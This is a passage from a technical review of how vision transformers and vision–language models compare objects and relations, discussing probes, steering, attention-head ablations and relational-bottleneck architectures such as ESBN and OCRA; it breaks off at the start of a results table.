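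Alternatively, the inserted vectors may be too unnatural to test the comparison fairly. A vector inserted at layer 2 or 3 passes through several more layers before the network compares the objects, and those layers could distort it. Random vectors would also put large values into any dormant directions in the subspace and could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to equality.

The four methods also differed in the network with 16-pixel patches, where the researchers built sums and averages separately for each of an object's four patches but copied a single sampled or random vector into all four. Real objects may not have identical vectors in all their patches. However, the network with one patch per object gave broadly similar results, so the copying is probably not the main cause.

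The failure of sampled vectors is more informative than that of random vectors. Sampled vectors have coordinates of realistic sizes, so their failure must come from how the coordinates combine. Random vectors may also be the wrong size, so we can conclude little from their failure alone.

Accuracy on real objects gives some idea of how much the limit matters. The CLIP network with 32-pixel patches, trained on all 256 objects, scored 95.8 percent on pairs with new shapes and colours and 90.5 percent on the matching task. This suggests that the comparison works on most of the states that new flat shapes produce. However, these shapes and colours were new only to fine-tuning, and CLIP's pretraining probably included similar ones. A better test of the two explanations would insert the vectors of real colours increasingly far from the 16 used in fine-tuning. Because every inserted vector would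 be natural, a drop in success would suggest that the comparison itself was failing.

### Directions for "same" and "different"

In the matching task, the network also has to keep the result of each comparison for a later step. The linear probe that Lepori and colleagues trained at each layer to read this result has one direction for "same" and another for "different", and it classifies a pair by which direction fits its internal state better. In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers add the "different" direction to both objects of a matching pair:

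x_new = x + d_different.

For a mismatched pair they add d_same. Within a layer, the added vector is identical for every pair, whatever the shapes and colours.

Suppose both pairs in an image match, so the correct answer is "same". Adding d_different to one pair should change the answer to "different". If only the other pair is mismatched, the correct answer is already "different", and adding the same vector to the matching pair should change it to "same". A vector that only pushed the final answer toward "different" would succeed in the first case and fail in the second. The intervention worked reliably at layer 5, which is good evidence that later layers use the direction as a representation of whether one pair matches. The two objects in a pair also attend to each other most strongly at layer 5.

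In every layer, the control, which adds the direction a pair already has, failed to change the answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Training a two-way probe pushes its two directions in opposite ways, so the control mostly moves a matching pair further onto the "same" side, which one would not expect to change the answer. Adding random vectors of equal length would test more directly whether the direction matters.

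Steering mostly fails in deeper layers, where the probe still works, probably because the network has already used the judgement. Attention between the two pairs peaks soon after layer 5, and what the probe reads from then on may be a leftover copy. The judgement might also have moved to the background patches that objects attend to in deeper layers, in which case editing only the object patches would miss the copy the network uses. The added vector may also be too short to have an effect in deeper layers, though vectors half and twice as long did not work much better in the DINO and ImageNet networks.

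The intervention worked extremely well in DINOv2 but much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE networks, even though MAE did well on the matching task. Lepori and colleagues infer that these three networks don't use one representation of "same" and one of "different" regardless of what the objects look like. The networks might have several representations, each for certain kinds of pair, or one that a linear probe cannot capture. Either way, a network can do well on familiar objects without a direction that researchers can use to change its output.

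A pairwise version of DINOv2 performed at chance on photorealistic scenes. The steering experiment used a version trained on the matching task, so the two results don't come from the same network. They still suggest that a direction that cleanly represents "same" for coloured shapes may not do so for other images. CLIP's directions are abstract in the sense that one vector works across the 256 training objects, and Lepori and colleagues call the comparison only "somewhat abstract".

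### Repairing networks trained from scratch

If a network fails because it represents or compares objects badly, encouraging the weak stage during training should help. Lepori and colleagues did this with transformers trained from random weights on only 32 of the 256 shape–colour combinations. They added one or two penalties, called auxiliary losses, to the usual penalty for wrong answers.

The disentanglement loss encourages the network to represent an object's shape and colour separately. At layer 3, one probe predicts the object's shape from one half of each patch's vector, and another predicts its colour from the other half. The probes' errors also change the transformer's weights, so the network learns to put shape information in one half and colour information in the other. This separation isn't guaranteed, because nothing in this description prevents the shape half from also containing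 colour information.

The pipeline loss concerns where the attention heads read. It encourages attention within each object in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. In the matching task it also encourages attention between the two pairs in layers 8 and 9. The researchers choose 4, 6 or 8 heads per layer at random before training and compute

pipeline loss = average over these layers of (1 − s),

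where s is the average score of the chosen heads for the desired kind of attention. The loss doesn't specify what a head should do with the information. A head could even satisfy the within-object part by having each patch attend only to itself.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Seen" refers to new images with the 32 combinations of shape and colour used in training, and "unseen" refers to new images with other combinations of the same shapes and colours.

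| Task | Added losses | Training images | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Pairwise | Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Pairwise | Pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Matching | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Matching | Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Matching | Pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Matching | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

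In the pairwise task, either loss alone raises accuracy on seen combinations to about 94 percent. Better object representations let the network learn to compare objects without further help, and guided attention likewise lets it learn usable representations.

On unseen combinations, where a familiar shape appears in an unfamiliar colour, accuracy drops by 8.5 points with the disentanglement loss but by only 1.6 with the pipeline loss. This is more surprising, because separating shape from colour should help most in these cases. It counts against a simple version of the idea that disentanglement produces generalization. The leak between the two halves could be one reason for the larger drop, since each shape appeared in only two colours during training and so partly predicted its colour.

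Matching is harder to improve. The pipeline loss alone raises training accuracy to 66.1 percent but leaves test accuracy at chance, which suggests that the network memorized some of its training images. The network solves the task only when trained with both losses, and its accuracy still falls to 77.4 percent on unseen combinations. The CLIP network scored about 98 percent on both seen and unseen combinations after fine-tuning on the same 32 combinations, so the two losses provide only part of the benefit of pretraining.

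The pipeline loss encourages both attention within objects, which helps build their representations, and attention between objects, which is used to compare them. Testing these parts separately is therefore more informative. In the pairwise task, encouraging only attention within objects raised accuracy on seen combinations from 76.5 to 88.8 percent, and encouraging only attention between the two objects raised it to 91.1 percent. The next table gives accuracy on the matching task for every choice of parts, first on seen combinations and then on unseen ones.

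| Attention encouraged | Without disentanglement loss | With disentanglement loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 / 50.0 | 49.4 / 50.7 |
| Within objects | 49.3 / 51.3 | 50.0 / 51.3 |
| Within pairs | 48.9 / 50.0 | 85.6 / 68.7 |
| Between pairs | 50.0 / 50.1 | 51.0 / 51.2 |
| Within objects and within pairs | 61.3 / 50.8 | 83.2 / 68.8 |
| Within objects and between pairs | 49.8 / 50.9 | 49.9 / 50.5 |
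| Within pairs and between pairs | 51.0 / 50.8 | 87.7 / 76.5 |
| All three | 50.1 / 50.1 | 91.4 / 77.4 |

Every network that scored above 80 percent had both the disentanglement loss and the encouragement to attend within pairs. A network with only these two reached 85.6 percent, so it learned the final step, comparing the two judgements, without being guided toward it. Encouraging attention between pairs mainly helped with unseen combinations. Encouraging attention within objects made little difference when the disentanglement loss was present, perhaps because both help build object representations.

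The two tables report different results for the same settings. Accuracy on seen combinations with both losses is 94.1 percent in one and 91.4 in the other, and with the disentanglement loss alone it is 54.4 or 49.4. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between about 50 and more than 80 percent is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

Lepori and colleagues take the results as evidence that a network can fail at either stage and that harder relational tasks need both. The experiment supports this for networks trained on 6,400 images. But the losses also give the network information that the answers "same" and "different" do not contain, including each object's shape and colour, which patches belong to it and which object it is paired with. A network without this help might learn the same solution from many more images. Repeating the steering experiment on the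 repaired matching network could show whether it has directions for "same" and "different" like those in CLIP.

### Attention heads that keep objects apart

The attention patterns show which layers connect the two objects, but Lepori and colleagues left identifying the heads and feed-forward blocks that compare them to future work. Later studies of individual heads have mostly examined how a network keeps objects apart. In *I Walk the Line* (2026), Tartaglini and Lepori describe heads that follow a continuous curve from patch to patch. Disabling these heads often made the network worse at representing which patches belong together, specifically in images where continuity could help. These heads help group patches into objects rather than compare the objects.

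*Objects as Addresses* (2026) is closer to the problem of comparing identical objects. It examines eight pretrained transformers on ordinary photographs, without fine-tuning them. One test compares two patches of the same zebra with two patches of different zebras in the same photograph. The test matches the pairs for distance and direction, so a head cannot succeed just because patches of one animal tend to be close together.

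An attention head compares a patch's query with the keys of all patches to determine which patches it takes information from, and their values determine what information it receives. In the best heads, queries, keys and attention weights distinguished individual animals with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the network. For the patches' vectors in the residual stream, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.63. Values in the same heads were better at distinguishing categories, such as zebras from other animals.

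Another experiment in the paper used a picture containing pixel-identical copies of a zebra. At layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2, the patches of each copy read, on average, from a different place. The paper calls this place the copy's address. When one copy moved, its address moved with it and the other's barely changed. Li and colleagues had found that later layers of DINOv2 increasingly group identical objects together. The two findings are compatible if the patches' vectors carry little information about individual objects but the places certain heads read from carry a lot.

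In *Objects as Addresses*, editing a position-dependent part of the query redirected the head to another individual in DINOv2 and most of the other networks. A head that compares two identical objects needs a similar way to read from the other one, because both look the same. The paper did not include a same–different task, so we don't yet know whether heads that compare objects find them this way.

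### Other relations and natural images

Researchers have studied spatial relations more than sameness in large multimodal models. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) looks for attention heads that carry the relations "above", "below", "left of" and "right of". For each head, it averages the output over prompts whose examples all show one relation. It then inserts this average while the model processes a prompt with uninformative examples, and measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes. Adding up the averages of the most effective heads gives a vector for the relation. The same procedure with examples of matching and mismatched pairs might identify heads that carry "same" and "different".

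Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, carried out interchange interventions on models that pass the output of a vision transformer to a language model. Each image showed three coloured squares in a row, and the question asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. The researchers took the language model's state at the last word of the question about one image (the source) and inserted it while the model processed a different image and question (the base). In one model, inserting the state at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the base square in the same position as the source answer. The state at these layers therefore carried the answer's position, not its colour. From layer 23 on, the model named the colour that answered the source question.

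Most of the information about position came from the vision transformer, and background patches also contained it. This makes it more plausible that background patches hold intermediate results in the same–different networks, although position and sameness may be stored differently. Cui and colleagues also strengthened the position signal in all patches of complex photographs, which corrected up to 55 percent of the models' earlier mistakes. The work on fine-tuned vision transformers has not included a comparable intervention on "same" and "different" in natural photographs.

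The layer where a relation is easiest to read also varies. *SpaRRTa* (2026) trained probes on two 24-layer transformers and read spatial relations most accurately at layers 18 and 20, while CLIP's judgement of whether a pair is the same or different becomes fully readable at about layer 5 of 12. The tasks and networks differ, and *SpaRRTa* did not intervene on the layers, so the later peak doesn't show that the networks compute spatial relations later.

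*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) studies relations beyond a single pair, using puzzles with rules such as constant shape or constant colour. It tests four architectures, including a vision transformer, and finds signs that the internal representations of new rules become compressed into subspaces shaped by the training rules. This resembles the limited-region explanation of the novel-vector test, but concerns new relations instead of new objects.

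A network may represent "same" with a different direction for each kind of image. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision networks for this problem, using concepts such as number and age. They checked, for instance, whether the change from two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits as for hand gestures. Several networks had separate directions for visually different kinds of image. Where a network had a shared direction, a probe trained on one kind could work on another. To test sameness in the same way, researchers could learn d_same and d_different from coloured shapes and add them, unchanged, to the network's representations of pairs of objects in photographs.

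## Object matching and relation matching in vision–language models

A vision–language model passes the output of a vision encoder to a language model, which answers in words. It can therefore attempt a matching task from a few example images, without fine-tuning. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi and colleagues gave such models a choice between an image that repeats the objects in the examples and one that repeats the relation among them. They conclude that early layers group images by object, later layers group them by relation, and a few attention heads carry the relation to the answer. The evidence for the last claim is weak, because the experiment can't distinguish heads that carry the relation from heads that carry the letter of the answer.

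### One new word with two possible meanings

The prompt contains two sample images, each described as a "XXX", and the model must choose whether Image A or Image B is also a XXX. Suppose one sample shows a row of circles and the other a row of triangles, both in the order small, large, small. One candidate, the relation match, shows squares in the same order. The other, the object match, reuses circles and triangles from the samples but does not follow that order.

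The relation is a pattern of equalities, such as ABA for small–large–small. Three objects allow five patterns: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. Colour and size each follow one of them, which gives 25 relations. With three colours and three sizes, there are 27 ways to colour three objects and 27 ways to size them, which gives 729 trials. Having so few colours and sizes limits how new the objects can be. An ABA pattern uses two of the three colours, so the next image has to reuse at least one of them, and often only the shape is entirely new.

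Either choice is a reasonable guess at what a new word means. The relation rate, the percentage of trials in which a model picks the relation match, therefore measures preference, not accuracy. A rate below 50 percent means the model prefers the object match. Because every trial appears in both orders, a rate of 50 percent can mean that the model has no preference or that it always gives the same letter. The task comes from research on children, who tend to move from object matches to relation matches as they grow older.

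### What changes the preference

The table gives the relation rate, in percent, for direct answers and for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
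| Gemma-4 26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Larger models in a family usually choose the relation match more often. Reasoning increases this rate most where a model would otherwise prefer the object match, but slightly lowers it in all three Qwen3.5 models in the table.

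Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relation in 42.5 percent of trials overall, but in 99.3 percent when only size varied within an image and 63.2 percent when only colour varied. It must therefore have chosen the relation in only about a third of the trials in which both varied. Its preference between objects and relations seems to depend on how complicated the relation is.

Increasing the number of objects per image from two to 20 also made relation matches more common. In InternVL3 14B, their rate rose from 10 to 83 percent. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the comparison became more abstract, because a model can also match large arrays by their visual variety.

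Random variation in colour and size had the opposite effect. Under the strongest variation, Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100 to 92 percent and Gemma-4 E4B from about 75 to 50. Part of the drop probably comes from the stimuli, since an object's colour is no longer clear at the higher noise levels.

The images contain another cue. The samples and the relation match each show a single shape, while the object match mixes shapes. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the object match a single shape as well, the rates of six models changed by at most two percentage points, so those models did not depend on the cue. However, no candidate combined new objects with the wrong pattern, so a model that always chose the candidate without familiar objects would score 100 percent. The noise results count against this explanation, because noise in colour and size does not make the new shape any more familiar.

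A harder test used the number of objects as the relation. If the samples show three red squares and three blue triangles, the relation match shows three green circles and the object match shows five red squares. The relation rate was 99.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82.5 for GPT-5.4. The perfect scores on colour and size patterns are therefore weak evidence of how these models handle other relations. InternVL3's rate still rose with model size, from 25.8 percent at 8B to 98.4 at 38B.

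### How similar the four images are in each layer

To follow the choice through the network, Minegishi and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of each image, which gives four vectors per layer and six pairwise similarities. They compared these similarities with two target matrices. The relation target has a 1 for each pair of a sample and the relation match, and a 0 for the other four pairs. The object target has a 1 for each pair of a sample and the object match, and a 0 for the other four. A layer's relation score is the correlation between its six similarities and the relation target, and its object score is their correlation with the object target.

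The two targets have the same mean and spread, so in any one trial the relation score is higher exactly when

sim(s₁, r) + sim(s₂, r) > sim(s₁, o) + sim(s₂, o).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the samples, r is the relation match and o is the object match. A crossover between the scores means the samples have become more similar to the relation match than to the object match. It does not show by how much, because a correlation ignores the size of the differences. If the two sample–relation similarities are 0.992 and the other four are 0.990, the relation score is still 1, the maximum.

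In Qwen3.5 4B, the object score was higher in the early layers, and the relation score overtook it about 45 percent of the way through the network, compared with about 30 percent in the 9B model. This order resembles the two stages in vision transformers. In the 0.8B model, the object score stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 throughout, and the relation score stayed near −0.6. If these similarities determined the answer, the model should have chosen the object match more often, but it chose the relation match 50.0 percent of the time. Some of the open models are strongly biased towards answering A, which might explain the mismatch.

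The shape cue is a more serious problem here than in the behavioural tests. A layer that only encoded whether an image contains one shape or several would group the relation match, but not the object match, with the samples. The control with single-shape object matches tests only the models' answers. Repeating the layer analysis on those images would show whether the later layers respond to the pattern of colours and sizes.

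### Heads that may carry only the answer's letter

Similarity scores don't show what the model uses, so Minegishi and colleagues intervened on individual attention heads in Gemma-4 26B, which has 30 layers. They paired a trial in which the relation match is Image A with one in which it is Image B. At the position where the model is about to answer, they replaced one head's output in the A trial with its output from the B trial and measured the change in

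logit(A) − logit(B),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a word before softmax.

Most heads had almost no effect. Head 12 in layer 28, labeled a relational head, lowered the difference by 1.02, which moves the model away from the relation match. Head 11 in layer 12, labeled an object head, had the largest effect in the other direction. In Gemma-4 31B, a single head in layer 58 of 60 lowered the difference by 11.7. Five other models also had their strongest relational head in the second half of the network.

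The two trials differ in which letter goes with the relation match, so even a head that carries only "the answer is A" would pass the test. If the trials show the same images in swapped order, as in the behavioural tests, the relation is the same in both. A head that stored only the pattern ABA would then have much the same output in each trial, and replacing that output would change little.

Language models seem to handle the answer letter separately from the choice of option. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied two text-only models on questions with four options. Linear probes could decode the winning option right after the last option, but could decode its letter only close to the answer. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the early signal followed the option and the late one followed the letter. *Answer, Assemble,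 Ace* (2024) describes earlier work on "correct letter heads", which read the answer letters and promote the right one. A head two layers from the output, acting on the last word before the answer, is a plausible candidate for this role.

None of the controls in the appendices separates the letter from the relation. Averaging over both orders removes a constant preference for A, but not a signal for whichever letter labels the chosen image.

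Different pairs of trials could show whether a head carries the pattern to be matched or the letter of the answer. Suppose that in the base trial the samples and Image A show ABA while Image B shows ABB. In the source trial, the samples and Image A show ABB while Image B shows ABA. Image A is the relation match in both trials. If the head carries the pattern, inserting its output from the source trial into the base trial should make the model match ABB and answer B. If it carries the letter, the answer should stay A.

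Setting heads to zero tests whether the model needs them. On 30 difficult trials in both orders, the intact Gemma-4 26B always chose the relation match. Its rate fell to 86.7 percent without the strongest relational head and to 50.0 percent without the three strongest. But if an object signal competes with the relation signal, removing the relation signal should push the rate below 50 percent, toward the object match. The object signal may be too weak in this model to decide the answer alone. A model that gives the same letter in both orders also scores 50 percent, and counting how often the altered model answered A would help to show whether that happened here.

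With step-by-step reasoning, the same altered model returned to 100 percent, so it can write the correct letter without these heads. Its written reasoning can describe the pattern and name the matching image, and the final letter can then come from that text. Minegishi and colleagues infer that reasoning improves accuracy by a separate route, through language. But the unaltered model had almost nothing to gain, since reasoning raised its rate only from 99.7 to 100 percent. The inference would be stronger if the same ablation left the gains intact in a model such as Gemma-4 E2B.

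### The ablation on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Minegishi and colleagues tested Gemma-4 26B on 66 puzzles and Gemma-4 31B on 80. In both models, zeroing the three strongest relational heads lowered accuracy more than zeroing three random heads. They conclude that the models use the same relational heads for these puzzles.

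The result is evidence that the relational heads do more than choose between A and B, because the answer here is a grid of numbers. But the researchers picked these heads for their large effect on the output, and removing such heads may disrupt many tasks. Random heads are therefore a weak control, and equally influential heads from the same layers would be a better one. The appendix lists an ablation of the three strongest object heads, which would have been informative, but the paper reports no result for it.

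The accuracy measure is also lenient. Gemma-4 26B normally solves about 23 percent of the puzzles completely, but this fell to nearly zero in every ablation condition, so the researchers counted correct cells instead. When a puzzle's rule changes only a few cells, a model can get most of the grid right by copying the input.

### Binding features to objects

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used the kind of contrast that the relational-head experiment lacks. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of two objects and a caption that described one and stopped before describing the other. In one condition, the source image showed the same objects with their positions swapped, which changed only the position of the undescribed object. In the other, a new object replaced the undescribed one in the same position, so only the features changed.

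Replacing the outputs of heads in layers 18 to 21 had an effect in the position condition, and replacing those of heads in layers 21 to 27 had an effect in the feature condition. The model therefore seems to work out where the undescribed object is and then read its features from that position. Assouel and colleagues tested this in a related task with four objects by swapping the position signals of two of them in layers 21 to 28. The model then named the colour of the other object in the pair, with success scores of 93 to 99 percent.

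The binding problem is how to represent that "red" goes with "square" and "blue" with "circle". One solution is to use a position to keep an object's features together. Campbell and colleagues found in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) that models make more binding errors when an image contains more objects or when the objects share features. Assouel and colleagues later traced such errors to failures of the position signals and corrected some of them by intervening.

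Binding errors could explain some mistakes in comparing objects. To recognize the pattern small–large–small, a model has to assign each size to the right position, and two of the objects share a size. In a same–different task, half of the pairs share all their features. But binding errors can't be the main reason models choose the object match, since adding objects made that choice less common.

Newer models still have related problems. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that performance drops in cluttered scenes and when objects share features. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5 percent of scenes and recognized 95.9 percent of shapes shown one at a time. But it had trouble identifying many shapes at once, and counted the shapes of a particular class correctly in only 72.0 percent of scenes.

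### Shapes without names

The objects and patterns in the relation-matching task all have familiar names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on shapes with and without such names. A model had to match a marked shape in one image to one of four shapes in another. The shapes were either common ones, such as stars and circles, or random closed curves. The table gives the accuracy of three sizes of Qwen3-VL in percent. Guessing gives 25%.

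| Model | Named shapes, direct | Named shapes, reasoning | Random curves, direct | Random curves, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 54.1 | 97.3 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| 4B | 93.5 | 99.4 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| 8B | 99.7 | 99.9 | 57.1 | 37.7 |

Reasoning improved the models' performance on named shapes but worsened it on curves, for which they tended to invent misleading descriptions. The gains seen with red circles and blue triangles may therefore not extend to objects that are hard to describe. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the curves improved accuracy, but training them directly on matching worked better. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to match words, although they could learn to compare shapes.

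Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes part of this explanation. On random curves, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 percent of questions correctly, while a linear probe at the answer position reached 64 percent. The gap was almost the same for named shapes, so names seem to help the model make the comparison but not use the result. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe reads changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the model had information about the match that it did not use in its answer.

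Zhang also identified 32 heads that link the two images, choosing them by whether each shape in the second image attends to its copy in the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy from 41.2 to 24.0 percent, which is chance level. Doing the same to other heads lowered it by at most 3.6 points, even when those heads normally read about as much from the first image. Because Zhang selected the heads by what they attend to rather than by their effect on a letter, this is better evidence of a comparison than the relational-head experiment, but it concerns matching objects, not relations.

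Abstract puzzles give some idea of how newer models do on other relations. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 70.9 percent across five kinds of puzzle, including odd-one-out puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 30.2 percent on the odd-one-out puzzles, close to the average of much weaker models, although it always chose the relation match in the colour and size task.

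## Architectures built to learn equality: the relational bottleneck

Some researchers build the comparison into the network instead of leaving it to training. Their networks compute how similar the objects are to one another and pass only these similarities to the later layers. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to reasoning. It suits tasks whose answers depend only on those relations, such as judging whether two objects are the same, but not tasks such as naming the first object.

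### One matrix for every ABA sequence

Take the sequence A, B, A with A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The inner product of A with itself is 1, and that of A with B is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. All the inner products together form this matrix:

| | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Let C = (0, 1) and D = (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is also 0.6, so the sequence C, D, C gives the same matrix. Layers that receive only the matrix must produce the same output for both sequences, even if C and D never occurred in training. For any A and B of length 1 with inner product c, the matrix rows for ABA are (1, c, 1), (c, 1, c) and (1, c, 1). For ABB they are (1, c, c), (c, 1, 1) and (c, 1, 1).

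A different c changes the matrix but leaves the ones in place. The later layers still have to learn how close to 1 a value must be to count as "same", and they may misclassify a pair with c = 0.98. A network could also, in principle, memorize the training pairs. Five training objects form ten pairs of different objects, and if each pair has its own value of c, the network could recognize the pairs by those values.

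Inner products also depend on the vectors' lengths, so they measure sameness reliably only if the vectors have similar lengths. For example, the inner product of (0.5, 0) with itself is only 0.25, while the inner product of the different vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) is 2.

### Three ways to withhold the objects

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) of Webb and colleagues receives one image at a time. An encoder turns the image into a vector z and stores it in a memory. A recurrent network, the controller, writes a vector of its own beside it as a label. When the next image arrives, the ESBN compares its vector with the stored ones by inner products and retrieves a weighted average of their labels. Each stored image also gets a confidence value,

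confidence = σ(γ(z_old · z_new) + β),

where γ and β are learned numbers and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The controller receives labels and confidence values but never the image vectors.

In the same–different task, the answer therefore depends only on the confidence value. When the second image arrives, the memory has a single entry, so that entry's label gets all the weight whatever the images show. The controller wrote the label before receiving any information about the images, so the label is the same in every trial. Removing the confidence values impaired the ESBN on same–different and on relational match-to-sample (RMTS), but not when it had to continue a pattern like ABA, where finding the best match is enough.

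Kerg and colleagues introduced CoRelNet in 2022. It computes the whole inner-product matrix at once, without a memory, and passes it to an ordinary network. Webb and colleagues point out in their review that one lookup in the ESBN's memory amounts to computing one row of this matrix. Computing all the rows in parallel makes training easier because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through a series of steps.

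Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, put the same constraint into a transformer. For object i, an attention head computes

output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j,

where the weights w_ij come from inner products between the objects, after a softmax. In ordinary self-attention the value v_j comes from object j, so the object's features pass to the next layer. In relational cross-attention, v_j is a learned vector that may stand for "the j-th position" but has nothing to do with what is there. If we use the raw inner products of the ABA example, the first row, (1, 0.6, 1), becomes weights of about 0.37, 0.25 and 0.37. The output is then 0.37v₁ + 0.25v₂ + 0.37v₃ for every A and B with that similarity.

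The Abstractor computes each inner product from two separate projections, a query and a key, so it can represent relations with a direction, such as "greater than". It has less equality built in than the other two designs, because an object's query may match another object's key better than its own.

Altabaa and colleagues report that the Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer on purely relational sequence tasks. In an object-sorting experiment, it also learned much faster than a version with standard cross-attention. This control is useful because the rest of the design is unchanged.

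### Learning from two characters

Webb and colleagues tested the ESBN on their set of 100 written characters, with each character in its own image. They used four tasks. The first two were same–different and RMTS. In the third, identity rules, the first row of images followed the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network chose one of four candidates to complete a second row with the same pattern. In the fourth, the network had to identify the missing member of a set of three. They held out 0, 50, 85 or 95 characters for testing. The most extreme same–different condition used only two training characters, which gave four training problems.

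The ESBN scored at least 95 percent on every task at every level. The comparison networks were an LSTM, a transformer, a relation network, two networks with ordinary external memories and one other relational design. The transformer and the relation network had some success with new characters on same–different and RMTS, but none of the comparison networks generalized in the most extreme conditions. On the three harder tasks, the ESBN learned its training problems within 100 to 200 updates, while the others took thousands or tens of thousands. An external memory alone does not explain the ESBN's results, since two of the networks that failed to generalize also had one.

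A normalization step helped all the networks, however. For each coordinate of the image vectors, it subtracts the mean over the images being compared and divides by their standard deviation. With only two images, this step does much of the comparison itself. Suppose a coordinate is 0.50 for one image and 0.51 for the other. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the values become −1 and 1. Values of 0.1 and 0.9 would also become −1 and 1, but two equal values both become 0.

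Apart from any learned rescaling, every matching pair therefore has the same representation after this step, whatever it shows, so equality is almost explicit before the ESBN compares anything. The same applies in RMTS, where each pair is normalized separately. This may explain why some of the other networks coped with new characters, and nearly all of them generalized significantly worse without the step. The ESBN's advantage in the extreme conditions still holds, because the other networks received the same normalized vectors.

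### A difference of one pixel

Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the ESBN did not learn an abstract relation. They trained it on closed curves, with each curve in its own image. When the curves were centred, the ESBN learned the task in fewer than 20 passes through the data and generalized perfectly to 13 other kinds of shape. When the curves were in random positions, it never learned the task. Training hardly changed the encoder, so nearly all the learning took place in the controller.

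Puebla and Bowers then gave the trained networks pairs of random-noise images. The probability of "same" was almost 1 for identical images and almost 0 as soon as a single pixel differed. Changing one pixel would barely affect a plain inner product. If they kept the normalization step of the published ESBN, it probably caused this sensitivity, because it scales tiny differences up to the size of large ones.

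Puebla and Bowers call this a shortcut, but whether it is one depends on the definition of "same". If "same" means exact identity, as it does for Geiger and colleagues, the ESBN's answers to the noise images were correct. But under that definition, the designers supplied most of the solution. The ESBN starts with an inner product and only has to learn which values mean "same", whereas in the four-unit solution, training has to find the weights that the comparison depends on.

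Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, attributed the ESBN's brittleness to its lack of any mechanism for picking out objects. Puebla and Bowers reject this explanation because each image in their test contained only one curve. They are right that isolating an object isn't enough, since the network also has to separate what the object looks like from where it is.

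### Splitting the image into slots

The model that Webb, Mondal and Cohen propose, Object-Centric Relational Abstraction (OCRA), does both. It begins with slot attention, in which a fixed number of vectors called slots compete for regions of the image. The researchers first train the slots to reconstruct images, which encourages each slot to take one object. OCRA then computes two vectors for each slot, z for its features and m for its position, and describes a pair of objects by

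r = (z₁W · z₂W)u + m₁M + m₂M.

Here W and M are learned matrices and u is a learned vector. The inner product in brackets is a single number, so the features can only change u's length or reverse its direction. The position terms record which two objects the number belongs to. A transformer receives r for every pair and no other information about the objects. The position terms could still leak features, because a non-linear function of m might recover an object's shape, so the researchers keep this step linear.

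The next table shows percentage scores after training on five characters and testing on the other 95. Each image contains all the objects of a problem, shifted randomly by up to five pixels. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, took most of the scores from the OCRA study and added their own network, SLOT-DWN. GAMR's controller moves attention around the image and stores what it finds in a memory, instead of using slots. Guessing gives 50, 50 and 25.

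| Network | Same–different | RMTS | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
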